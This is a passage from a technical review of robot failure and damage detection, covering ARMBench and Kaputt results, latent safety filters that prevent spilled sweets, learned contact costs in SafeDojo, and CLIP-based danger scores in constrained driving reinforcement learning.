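Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent result on ARMBench in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*. They trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to give a verdict (success or failure) and a written explanation. The model then takes its own answers as input and revises them over several rounds. It produces several such chains of answers and selects the one with the highest confidence.

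It was correct on 72.5% of the ARMBench examples. Three open general-purpose models scored between 48% and 50%, no better than guessing. Claude 3.7, a commercial model from 2025, scored 59%, or 65% when given three worked examples. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

This accuracy is hard to compare with the scores from 2023. If half of the test examples were failures, as the 50% accuracy for guessing suggests, the old video baseline's rates would correspond to an accuracy of (0.73 + 0.87) / 2 = 80%, and the warehouse requirement to 97%. The two teams may have used different examples, so the older network isn't necessarily better. But there's no sign here that detection on ARMBench has come much closer to the requirement. The newer model does add an explanation, which could help an engineer find out why packages keep opening.

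Qi and colleagues also tested their model on Sparrow-Fail, a separate set of warehouse recordings, where it scored 73.3%. The name refers to Amazon's Sparrow robot system, whose team also operated the arm in ARMBench. More recent benchmarks don't necessarily test for damage. *FailBench* (2026), for example, gives each robot attempt a single label for whether it succeeded, so a torn package that reached the right tray might count as a success.

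Amazon has since published a larger dataset of damaged items, *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025), with 29,316 labelled pictures of defective items. The pictures show products in trays, photographed from above under constant lighting, and cover seven kinds of defect, including holes, dents, spills and missing units. Three people labelled each picture independently, and the majority decided. Some cases remained doubtful, such as a stripe on a CD case that could be either a crack or a reflection. In another picture, a pack of detergent looks intact until one notices the powder next to it on the tray.

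The best network, trained on the full set of labelled examples, found 59% of the defects at a false positive rate of 1%. This is the closest published comparison with the requirement of 95%, although the pictures and defects differ from ARMBench's. The network could find 98% of the defects, but only at a precision of 50%, which, given the mix of the test set, means it would wrongly flag about 46% of the harmless items. Many of its false positives were oddly shaped products or packaging whose design looks like damage, such as a printed hole.

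These scores also depend on having many damaged examples. Höfer and colleagues trained a similar network on data in which only 1% of items were defective, still a higher share than in the stowing robot's record. Its average precision (roughly the area under the precision-recall curve) fell from 91% to 58%. Models not trained on these pictures did little better than chance.

To find enough defects, the team trained a classifier on items that warehouse staff had flagged, then used it to search for more. This method collects rare events efficiently, but kinds of damage that both the staff and the classifier tend to miss will be scarce in the data, and the test scores will hardly reflect them.

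The photographs are also limited as a source of costs because they show that an item is damaged but not whether the robot damaged it. To tell, a training program would need a picture of the same item from before the robot touched it. The dataset's reference pictures were taken on other occasions when the same product passed through the warehouse, and some show different packaging or defects. The team's trained networks did worse when given these pictures.

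### Drops that do no damage

In 3,767 of the stowing robot's 100,000 attempts (3.8%), an item fell to the floor. Falls caused a little over a quarter of the 244 cases of damage, or at least 61. If the true number is close to 61, only about 2 in 100 falls did damage that the annotators could see. In the SlipSense trials, 5 in 100 slips ended in a lost object, so a slip would be an even weaker sign of damage than it is of a drop. The share of falls that cause damage may be much higher in a kitchen, however, because soft or well-packed goods survive falls that would break a glass.

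Drops are easier to label than damage. The warehouse's item-tracking system recognised falls and failed insertions automatically, and people only confirmed them, but Hudson and colleagues mention no automatic label for damage. Qi and colleagues point out that success and failure labels can often come from system logs. A log may show that an item never arrived, but it won't show that a book arrived creased.

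Amazon already uses outcome data to choose the robot's actions, but with speed as the goal. For each possible combination of item, shelf space and movement, one version of the planning software predicts the chance of success p and computes

expected rate = p · (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) · N/(T + t₀)

Here N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time used so far, and t₁ and t₀ are the predicted durations of a successful and a failed attempt. This version stowed about 7% more items per hour than the earlier planning method.

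The formula has no separate term for damage, although Hudson and colleagues call damage a high-cost outcome that could make the system commercially unviable. A crushed box counts as a failure, the same as an attempt in which the robot safely keeps hold of the item and sends it back. The crushed box may even reduce the expected rate slightly less, because quicker failures have a smaller effect on it. For simple insertions, attempts that ended with the item safely back in storage took 18 seconds on average, while those that ended in a fall, damage or another defect took 10.

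Measures for Amazon's other robots can also leave out damage. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports how often a robot missed a package, found no feasible way to pick one, or picked up several at once, but a robot could do well on all three measures and still tear packages.

A damage penalty would be easy to add to the stowing formula, but the software would then have to predict the chance of damage for every option. The 100,000 checked attempts contain only 244 examples to learn from, divided among falls, folded pages, crushed boxes and several rarer causes.

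## Spilled sweets and a policy trained to prevent them

Nakamura and colleagues made a robot arm spill sweets on purpose and trained a detector on the recordings. They then used the detector's output to train a policy that prevents spills. Another policy, or a person with a controller, does the task, and the spill-prevention policy takes over when a spill would otherwise become unavoidable. The team calls the combination a latent safety filter.

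### Scoring a picture for spilled sweets

The Franka Research 3 arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles from a table, and a single sweet outside the bag counted as a failure. One camera near the table and one on the wrist recorded 15 images per second. The team collected 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the arm gripping the bag without a spill, and 150 of the arm spilling sweets.

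The lead author labelled the recordings by hand in about two and a half hours, or seven seconds each. Labelling was quick because spilled sweets stay spilled, so marking one frame per recording was enough. Everything before that frame counted as safe and everything after it as unsafe.

DINOv2, a pretrained image network that the team left unchanged, divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Together these numbers form the latent state z. A second network, the world model, predicts the next latent state from the arm's position, its actions and the latent states of the last three frames. It learns how a soft bag folds and how sweets roll from examples in the recordings, so nobody had to write equations for either.

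The detector is a small network, l(z), that turns a latent state into one score, positive for safe and negative for a spill. Training minimises

loss = average over safe images of max(0, δ − l(z)) + average over unsafe images of max(0, δ + l(z))

where δ is a positive margin. Suppose δ is 0.5. A safe image with a score of 0.8 adds nothing to the loss, one with 0.2 adds 0.3, and one with −0.4 adds 0.9. For unsafe images the signs are reversed. Without the margin, the network could bring the loss to zero by giving every image a score of zero. Because the formula averages safe and unsafe images separately, the unsafe ones carry the same total weight even if they are much rarer.

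### From a late detector to an early warning

The classifier can recognise a spill only once sweets have left the bag. By then the spill may have been unavoidable for some time, for instance since the robot jerked the bag up by its closed end. To find the moment when a spill becomes unavoidable, the team computes a safety value for each latent state:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here a is an action and z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after that action. The max picks the best available action, and the min keeps the lower of the present score and the best possible future value. V(z) is therefore the lowest score the robot will reach from z onwards if it makes the best choice at every step. If V(z) is negative, no action can prevent the spill.

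An invented example with three states shows how this works:

| State | Sweets outside the bag? | l | Possible next states | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag at rest in the gripper | No | 0.8 | At rest, or jerked up | 0.8 |
| Bag jerked up | Not yet | 0.6 | Sweets on the table | −1 |
| Sweets on the table | Yes | −1 | Sweets on the table | −1 |

We calculate the values backwards from the last state. Sweets on the table stay there, so the last state has a value of −1. Once the bag has been jerked, the sweets can only end up on the table, so that state has a value of min{0.6, −1} = −1. When the bag is at rest, the robot can keep still or jerk it. Keeping still is better, so that state has a value of 0.8.

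The classifier gives the jerked bag a score of 0.6 because nothing has fallen out yet, but the bag's safety value is already −1. The recursion has carried the label from the third state back to the second, so nobody has to label the jerk itself as dangerous. In a longer sequence, repeated updates carry the label back one step at a time until they reach a state where some action still avoids the spill.

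Before the task policy takes each action, the filter uses the world model to predict the next state and checks that state's value. If the value is above a threshold (0.3 on the real arm), the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the safety policy replaces it with the action that leads to the highest value. In the example, the filter would block the jerk while the bag is still at rest.

A real latent state contains about 100,000 numbers per camera, so the team couldn't fill in a table. It used reinforcement learning to train one network to estimate V and another to choose the safest action. Both learned from sequences that the world model predicted, so this stage of training spilled no further sweets. To make the updates settle on a single answer, the team also mixed a little of the present score into every value:

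V(z) = (1 − γ) · l(z) + γ · min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

With their γ of 0.9999, the value of the jerked bag changes only from −1 to −0.9998.

Unlike the constrained training described at the start, this method has no budget and no multiplier. It uses the worst moment rather than the sum of costs, so a failure still counts after the spilled sweet rolls out of view.

The classifier's errors also affect the values of earlier states. If it misses the spill in the example and scores it 0.5, the jerked bag gets a value of 0.5 and the filter allows the jerk. If it wrongly scores the bag at rest as −0.1, the filter overrides the task policy whenever the robot holds the bag. Misses are especially harmful because the safety policy maximizes value, so it may steer the robot towards spills that the classifier scores as safe.

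### Toppled blocks in simulation

The team also tested the method on a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one 28-step example, the arm bumps into the red blocks about halfway through. The safety value turns negative at step 14, when the blocks begin to tip, but the classifier signals a failure only at step 28, when they have fallen.

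At the real arm's rate of 15 steps per second, those 14 steps would take nearly a second. But a negative value means it's already too late, so a filter has to act before step 14. This is why it checks the predicted next state and the team set the threshold above zero (0.4 in this task).

The team ran each method from 50 random starting positions:

| Method | Lifted without toppling | Toppled a red block | Neither |
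|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Constrained baseline, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Constrained baseline, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The constrained baseline, SQRL, used the same world model and classifier, but it estimated each action's risk of leading to a violation and blocked the action if that risk exceeded a chosen limit. Halving the limit reduced toppling from 28% to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. The latent safety filter toppled slightly fewer blocks than SQRL with the lower limit and finished the task in every run in which nothing fell.

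The task policy's reward already included a toppling penalty whose weight the team had tuned, so the 36% is what remained after a fixed penalty. However, violations fell only from 18 to 10 with the filter, and a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight if the filter had no effect. The team also reports only one threshold for its own filter, so the table doesn't show whether the filter is less sensitive to the choice of threshold than the baseline.

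### Skittles, and then M&M's

To test the filter on the real arm, the team needed a policy that would spill often. They trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so nothing could fall out. The same movement usually empties an open bag. They then recorded 15 runs per method, counting only those in which the robot gripped the bag.

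The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6%. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be from about 8% to 55%.

The filter also made the spills smaller. With it, the robot spilled a single sweet in three of the four remaining failures and 24% of the bag in the fourth. Without it, the policy often spilled around 85% of the bag.

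A second policy, trained to grip the bag in the middle, lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with a policy that was already careful. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed sideways swings, and allowed a lift by the open end.

The paper's introduction mentions the 63.6% reduction alongside an F1 score of 0.984, but that score comes from a simulated toy car avoiding a round obstacle, not from the sweets task. It measures the safety value rather than the classifier, with "safe" as the positive class. Recomputed with "unsafe" as the positive class, the F1 score is about 0.95, with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 2.7%.

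Nakamura and colleagues don't report the spill classifier's error rate, even in the appendix. The closest figure comes from Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, who filmed a robot pouring rice from a bottle. A simple classifier on their camera model's latent state recognised visible spills with 99.4% accuracy and 98.8% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe examples). If a quarter of the images showed a spill, roughly the share in another of their tests, recall would be about 98% and the false positive rate well below 1%. Visible spills in a fixed scene therefore seem fairly easy to detect.

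Predicting spills is harder, as a test with unfamiliar bags suggests. The team replayed a movement known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene. The filter had trained only with red Skittles bags on a wooden table, but it also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black cloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. The team suspects that the image features carried over to the new bags but the world model's predictions of how a bag moves did not.

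A filter of this kind also covers only the failure it was trained on, and adding another requires recomputing the safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training the filter with many images, each specifying a state to avoid. A user can then specify a new failure with a single image.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model can make a dangerous action look harmless if its training data contain nothing similar. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car drives towards an obstacle that it never entered during training. The model predicts that the car will enter the obstacle and then suddenly reappear in a safe place.

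Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several small networks (five for the robot arm) to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. The score in the recursion becomes

min{ l(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where u is the disagreement, ε is the highest disagreement allowed, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the score is negative, and the recursion steers the robot away just as it would from a spill. The team sets ε by conformal prediction, so that familiar movements rarely exceed it.

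In one simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Method | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter with uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 38% |

With a different task policy, trained on demonstrations, the original filter raised failures from 44% to 51%. The new filter reduced them to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the team replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with the new one.

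Seo and colleagues also measured how a filter depends on its failure data, again with the toy car. They started with 1,000 safe recordings and added random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. Filter quality here is the balanced accuracy of the safety value, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Random recordings added | Classifier accuracy | Original filter | Filter with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
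| 0 | 82% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 90% | 79% | 93% |
| 100 | 89% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 96% | 97% | 97% |

When trained without any failures, the classifier was 82% accurate, but always answering "safe" would do about as well because the obstacle covers only about a fifth of the area. With this classifier, the original filter was no better than guessing. It was still much worse than the version with uncertainty when classifier accuracy was around 90%, and matched it only at 96%. However, adding recordings also improves the world model, so the classifier may not account for all of the gain.

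Networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery patch where the toy car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and both the original filter and the one that used uncertainty let the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. They use the recent differences to set a radius around the next prediction. The filter then uses the lowest safety value within that radius, so large errors make it more cautious. In the slippery patch, the filter turned the car away in time.

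This approach might also help with an unfamiliar bag of sweets, since the predictions would become inaccurate as soon as the bag moved differently from familiar ones. But the filter can react only after an error appears in the images, and a fast spill may leave it only a few frames to react.

### Damage that doesn't show on camera

Even an accurate world model can't use information that its sensors never recorded. In the rice experiment, the bottle was opaque and could be full or empty. A camera can detect rice on the plate, but before any rice lands there, a full bottle looks the same as an empty one.

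Kim and colleagues had the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times. The camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used data from a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake only once.

They then lowered each model's alarm threshold until the model would let through only about 12% of spills. In new trials, both models let through 14% of spills, but the camera-only model stopped 82% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 40% for the model with touch. A robot can therefore meet a limit on spills without being able to predict them, but only by refusing most of its work.

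Some damage is invisible even after it has happened. In another experiment, a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. Failures were labelled automatically from temperatures measured by an infrared camera. A classifier using ordinary colour images reached an accuracy of 87%, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%. The robot left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials when its filter was trained on colour images alone, but lifted it every time when the filter also used infrared.

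The extra sensor may be needed only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received colour images and had to predict the infrared images as well. With only the colour camera, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It couldn't measure the temperature, so it often lifted the pan earlier than necessary, but it had apparently learned that lifting keeps the wax from overheating.

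Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, offer a way to calculate how much caution such gaps force on a filter. They sort recorded actions into groups with similar latent states and similar movements, and compute

overlap = safe actions in groups that also contain an unsafe action / all safe actions

A filter that makes one decision per group can block every recorded unsafe action only by also blocking every safe action in the mixed groups, which contain both kinds. If 150 of 1,000 safe actions fall into mixed groups, the filter has to block at least 15% of safe actions, however well its classifier is trained. A filter that makes finer distinctions can block fewer safe actions, but it can't separate a safe and an unsafe case with exactly the same latent state.

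Some of the overlap arises because the world model discards details that matter for safety. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the safety labels: training a classifier on top of an already trained world model, as in the Skittles experiment; training the world model with them, as in the block task; and training a separate image network only to judge safety. In a simulated navigation task, the separate network had the lowest overlap. When all three filters were calibrated to the same limit on missed hazards, it also blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. The separate network can use image details that the world model discards, but it can't detect anything the image doesn't show, such as the contents of an opaque bottle.

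## Policies trained against learned or pretrained cost signals

A latent safety filter corrects a careless policy while the robot is working. Training against a cost should instead produce a careful policy, but a good detector isn't enough to ensure this. Training can go wrong even in a simulator, where a program can register every breakage without error.

### When detection is perfect

In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. In one version of the task, the block broke if the force on a fingertip rose by more than 3 newtons from one time step to the next. The reward was 5 points for a successful press and −0.5 for breaking the block, which also ended the episode.

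Policies trained on these rewards alone never learned the task. They broke the block a few times early on and then stopped touching it. If a touch succeeds with probability p, its average reward is 5p − 0.5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11. Touching the block would therefore have been better than avoiding it, even if it broke nine times out of ten. But the policies received penalties before they had ever received the reward for success, and avoiding the block scored zero, which was better than a penalty.

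Huang and colleagues then added a graded penalty for each fingertip:

penalty = m · (1 − a), with a = 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

Here m is the rise in force in newtons and a is how acceptable that rise is. The penalty is 0.12 for a rise of 1 newton, 1 for 2 newtons, and 2.6 for 3 newtons. Two touches that leave the block intact now get different scores, so a policy can learn to be gentler without breaking anything. Policies were better able to learn the fragile task with this penalty.

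On an unbreakable block, however, the same penalty made policies avoid contact altogether, whereas policies trained without it learned to press the block quickly but roughly. The team solved this by adding a curiosity bonus, which rewarded a policy for touches whose penalty it had predicted badly, as long as the penalty was small. Only the combination of penalty and bonus worked well on both tasks. The results were similar on a real robot hand pressing a foam block, where a force sensor determined whether the block counted as broken.

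A detector that only reports whether something broke gives the learner the first kind of signal, which failed. Its confidence score doesn't fix this, because a score of 0.4 means the glass may have broken, not that it came close to breaking. Huang and colleagues write that the acceptability function should ideally express the probability of damage and could be learned from real damage. They had too little data for that, so they chose its curve by hand.

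*Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ikemura, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same avoidance in a robot trained to pick up tofu. The simulator calculates the stress at many points inside the tofu, and the penalty combines the average stress with the median of the highest tenth of the values. The average alone would hide a pinched corner, and the single highest value fluctuates too much. The team also tried having the robot practise on a rigid block first and mixing in 20 human demonstrations.

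| Training | Picked up | Highest stress (pascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 90% | 32,900 |
| With stress penalty | 0% | – |
| With penalty and rigid block first | 90% | 22,600 |
| With penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 17,800 |
| With penalty and both aids | 98% | 16,900 |
| With both aids but no penalty | 98% | 24,700 |

The last two rows show that the penalty itself lowered the highest stress by about a third, and the aids account for the rest of the improvement. In a second task, pushing the tofu, the penalty lowered stress when combined with demonstrations but not with both aids. A VLA has already learned from demonstrations, so it is probably less likely than an untrained policy to stop attempting contact.

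Policies can also avoid the penalty while still handling the object. *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) reports that policies penalized for dropping an object learned to let go of it briefly and catch it again. These moves are unstable but don't cause a drop right away, so they weren't penalized, and training later broke down. Tripling the penalty reduced the number of drops. The paper's proposed method instead restricts the hand to actions that keep the grip stable, and it dropped nothing during training.

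### SafeDojo's contact predictor

*SafeDojo* replaces the simulator's cost with a learned one and uses it to train a VLA under the multiplier rule. The VLA practises entirely inside a world model, a 14-billion-parameter video generator that predicts camera images from the robot's actions. Practice therefore causes no further collisions, even in the simulator.

The data come from SafeLIBERO, four suites of four simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with an obstacle in the way. For each suite, the team used 1,500 recordings, 750 with a collision and 750 without, and the simulator labelled the steps with obstacle contact. The team trained the world model and two smaller networks on these recordings. One estimates from each predicted image whether the task is complete. The other, the safety head, takes the world model's current latent state and the next eight proposed actions,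 and outputs the probability of obstacle contact at each step.

The cost of an imagined attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so even a short collision can produce a high cost. An attempt can last 240 steps, or 512 in the suite with the longest tasks. If the head outputs 0.9 for 16 steps of a 240-step attempt and 0.02 for the other 224, the cost is 0.9, whereas the average over all steps would be 0.08.

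Very short collisions are still diluted. If the head outputs 1 for three of the 16 steps and 0 for the others, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. A policy could therefore hit the obstacle for three steps in every attempt and stay within the budget of 0.2. The hard contacts that Fan and colleagues observed were about this short, and a glass can crack in much less than one step.

For each starting scene, the VLA produces 16 imagined attempts, and the program compares them with each other:

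reward advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

cost advantage = (cost − average cost of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 costs

combined advantage = reward advantage − η · cost advantage

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive combined advantage, and less likely otherwise. The multiplier η has the same role as λ earlier. If an attempt's reward is one standard deviation above average and its cost is two standard deviations above average, its combined advantage is 1 − 2η. When η is 0.2, the combined advantage is 0.6, so training reinforces the attempt despite its high contact risk. When η is 0.6, it is −0.2, and training discourages the attempt.

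If none of the 16 attempts comes near the obstacle, their costs may differ only because of tiny errors in the safety head's output. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these differences to the same scale as the difference between a clean attempt and a crash, so the policy learns partly from noise.

The team compared SafeDojo with several other methods that start from the same VLA. AEGIS overrides dangerous actions using measured geometry. SafeVLA trains directly in the simulator under a cost limit, with a cost that isn't learned. WMPO trains in a world model like SafeDojo but uses only the reward. These are the results with obstacles close to the target object (the last column averages the figures that the team gives for each task):

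| Method | Task completed | Completed without collision | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting VLA | 52.12% | 39.00% | 36% |
| AEGIS | 32.38% | 28.50% | 19% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 29% |
| WMPO | 60.62% | 44.88% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 27% |

SafeDojo's lead of 8.25 percentage points over SafeVLA comes mostly from completing more tasks, since the two collided about equally often. The comparison with WMPO is more informative about the learned cost, because both methods train in a world model. SafeDojo collided in 27% of episodes, compared with 36% for WMPO. When the obstacles were moved to positions that none of the methods had trained on, SafeDojo and SafeVLA scored almost the same, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

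SafeDojo does appear to need less unsafe data. One SafeVLA training run involved 4,282 unsafe attempts, while SafeDojo used 750 per suite. The difference would matter a great deal if each unsafe attempt broke something.

The learned cost showed a clearer benefit on a real arm. The team placed a box in the robot's path in five tasks and ran each method ten times per task. SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box. WoVR, which also uses a world model but has no cost, completed 33, but only 11 without touching the box. The team used no recordings of real collisions. Fifty attempts per method is a small sample, but the gap between 35 and 11 is far too large to be luck.

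When the team removed the safety head, safe completions on one simulated task fell from 48% to 38%. If each version ran for 50 episodes, as the scores suggest, the fall was from 24 to 19 and could easily be chance. The starting value of the multiplier made a bigger difference. Safe completions on the same task were 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

This sensitivity follows from the small number of updates, 20 to 100 per training run. Each update adds 0.05 times the difference between average cost and budget to η, so a difference of 0.1 moves η by only 0.005. The multiplier rule is meant to avoid dependence on a hand-picked weight, but in such a short run the hand-picked starting value acts much like a fixed weight.

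### What a high ROC-AUC leaves open

The safety head scored a random step with contact higher than a random step without contact 91% to 97% of the time (ROC-AUC), depending on the suite. The team measured this on held-out imagined sequences, the same kind of input the head scores in use.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but whether a policy meets the budget depends on their size. A head that output 0.4 for every contact and 0.3 for every harmless step would have a ROC-AUC of 100%. Yet the cost would never fall below 0.3, and the multiplier would keep rising even if the policy avoided every contact. If the head output 0.1 for contacts and 0.05 for harmless steps, ROC-AUC would still be 100%, but every policy would meet the budget.

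The version with a starting multiplier of 0.2 had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but apparently collided in 28% of its test episodes on that task. The two figures are compatible because the cost is an average of probabilities, not the share of episodes with a collision. The team notes that meeting the budget in imagination doesn't show that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment.

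The cost also measures contact with obstacles rather than damage. The labels don't record force, so brushing against a vase incurs the same cost as hitting it for the same length of time. The cost doesn't cover the object in the gripper, so if the robot drops the bowl or spills its contents, the only consequence is a possible loss of task reward. The same method could in principle use labels for drops or spills, but the world model would then have to predict how objects slip and liquids move accurately enough for training.

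### Frozen CLIP in simulated driving

A pretrained model might provide a cost without labelled accidents. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried this in driving simulators with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Without training CLIP further, they used it to compare images of the scene with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

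The simulator still supplied the actual collision cost. CLIP's scores entered training in two other places. A score for descriptions of good driving added a small bonus to the reward at each step. A danger score, averaged over a training epoch, went into the multiplier update, which then depended on

(measured cost − 25) + 0.01 · (average danger score − 0.5)

where 25 is the budget. In this first paper, from June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming presented the danger score as anticipatory. They expected it to rise as the car approached a barrier, so that the multiplier would rise before many collisions had accumulated. As an illustration they plotted a single drive in which the score rose several steps before the crash.

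Tetteh and Fleming's second paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026), doesn't support this. They tested whether CLIP's scores were higher shortly before a contact in 360 drives from the racing simulator, using windows from 1 to 40 steps. An ROC-AUC above 0.5 would mean they were, but all 96 values were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before a contact. Counting the steps since the start of the drive gave better predictions, with values of 0.51 to 0.61.

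The scores did respond to contact that was already happening. A measure derived from them distinguished frames with contact from frames without it at a ROC-AUC of about 0.8, but the team tested it on the same frames they had used to fit it. CLIP may therefore be of some use for detecting collisions, even though it doesn't predict them. A score that reliably falls before a crash could also serve as a warning if its sign were reversed, but checking that it reliably falls requires recorded crashes, which using a frozen model was meant to avoid.

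The danger score also had almost no effect on the multiplier. It averaged 0.624 in the relevant runs, so it added 0.01 × 0.124, or about 0.001, to the update, while the difference between measured cost and budget was typically about 15. In 8,572 training epochs, the added term never changed whether the multiplier should go up or down.

### Why an average loses the warning

Giving the danger score more weight would not have made it a warning, because averaging removes the timing. In a ten-step drive with a crash at step 7, a perfect warning signal would be 1 at steps 4, 5 and 6 and 0 otherwise, while a useless signal would be 1 only at steps 8, 9 and 10, after the crash. Both average 0.3, and the multiplier update uses only the average. In the racing simulator, an epoch contains 20,000 steps, or about 20 full drives, so the average doesn't even show which drive the danger arose in.

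Tetteh and Fleming show that, once training settles, the added term has the same effect as a slightly different budget. If the danger score's average rises and falls with the measured cost, the term enforces the original constraint with a budget of 24.999 instead of 25. A perfect crash detector would also shift the budget, but by a different amount.

The ordinary multiplier is also updated from an average, but the algorithm separately records the collision cost at the step where it occurs and learns to predict future cost from earlier states, so a crash counts against the actions that led to it. CLIP's danger score affected only the multiplier. A spill detector used only to update the multiplier would have the same problem, even if it timed each spill exactly.

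Adding the score to the cost at each step would preserve the timing, but a poor score can then do more harm. In their June paper, Tetteh and Fleming report that this raised catastrophes from 13% to 20% with one training algorithm. A score averaging 0.62 adds up to 620 over a 1,000-step drive, while the budget is 25. Unless developers scale the score down heavily or subtract its usual level, it penalizes the car mainly for how long it drives.

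### Fewer crashes, or less driving

The September paper compares final policies trained with and without CLIP. A catastrophe here is an episode whose cost is more than four times the budget. MetaDrive simulates road traffic, with more cars and larger maps at harder levels. In Bullet, a car has to reach a goal among obstacles.

| Setting | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change (points) |
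|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

Catastrophes fell by more than a third in the hardest setting and more than doubled in the easiest. The June paper reported nearly the reverse, with a fall from 41% to 26% at the medium level and no success at the hard level. Some of the difference is probably chance variation between training runs. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings, catastrophe rates differed from the first set by 7 to 8 points, and by 11.5 points on the hard-level runs that shared random seeds. The June paper also described its test scenarios as held out from training, whereas the September paper says all of its scenarios came from the training pool.

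Since the danger score barely changed the multiplier, any real effect must have come through the reward bonus. Part of the improvement at the hard level may come from inactivity. With CLIP, 28.6% of the episodes had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Average reward still improved, so the policies didn't simply stop driving.

Inactivity explains much more of the results in the racing simulator. None of 1,000 test drives finished the first of the route's seven stages. Across six groups of policies, average cost rose with progress (a correlation of 0.99), so the policies with the lowest cost were mostly those that moved least.

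In June, Tetteh and Fleming singled out one version because it stayed within the cost budget while earning a substantial return of about 32. In September, they tested its policies without the CLIP bonus, and the return was 0.06. Nearly all of the earlier return had come from the bonus for images that matched descriptions of good driving, while the car made hardly any progress. A pretrained signal can therefore distort both training and the measurement of whether training worked.

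### Close to a damage cost

Nobody seems to have published a manipulation policy trained with a learned detector of drops, spills or breakage as its constrained cost. This conclusion is tentative because researchers describe similar ideas as gentleness, fragility or failure avoidance, which makes relevant experiments easy to overlook. Much of the work on safer manipulation still uses formulas for its costs. *PACT* (2026), for example, penalizes gripper movements that deviate from the intended direction of approach.

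Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, come close, because they trained policies on a real arm and used a learned predictor to avoid failures during training. They give spilled water and broken glass as examples of the failures they want to prevent. Their three real tasks involve simpler ones:

- pushing an object without hitting a wall
- pushing an object past a decorative flower that a person keeps moving
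- kicking a ball without sending it out of bounds

The object in the first task wasn't actually fragile. The team simply counted every collision with the wall as damage.

For each task, a person first steered the robot to record 40 to 80 examples each of successes, recoveries from near-failures, and failures, which took 30 to 60 minutes in total. A world model trained on the successes and failures then predicted the probability of failure within the next few steps. Whenever that risk exceeded a threshold, a separate recovery policy chose the action, and the task policy learned from the resulting sequence.

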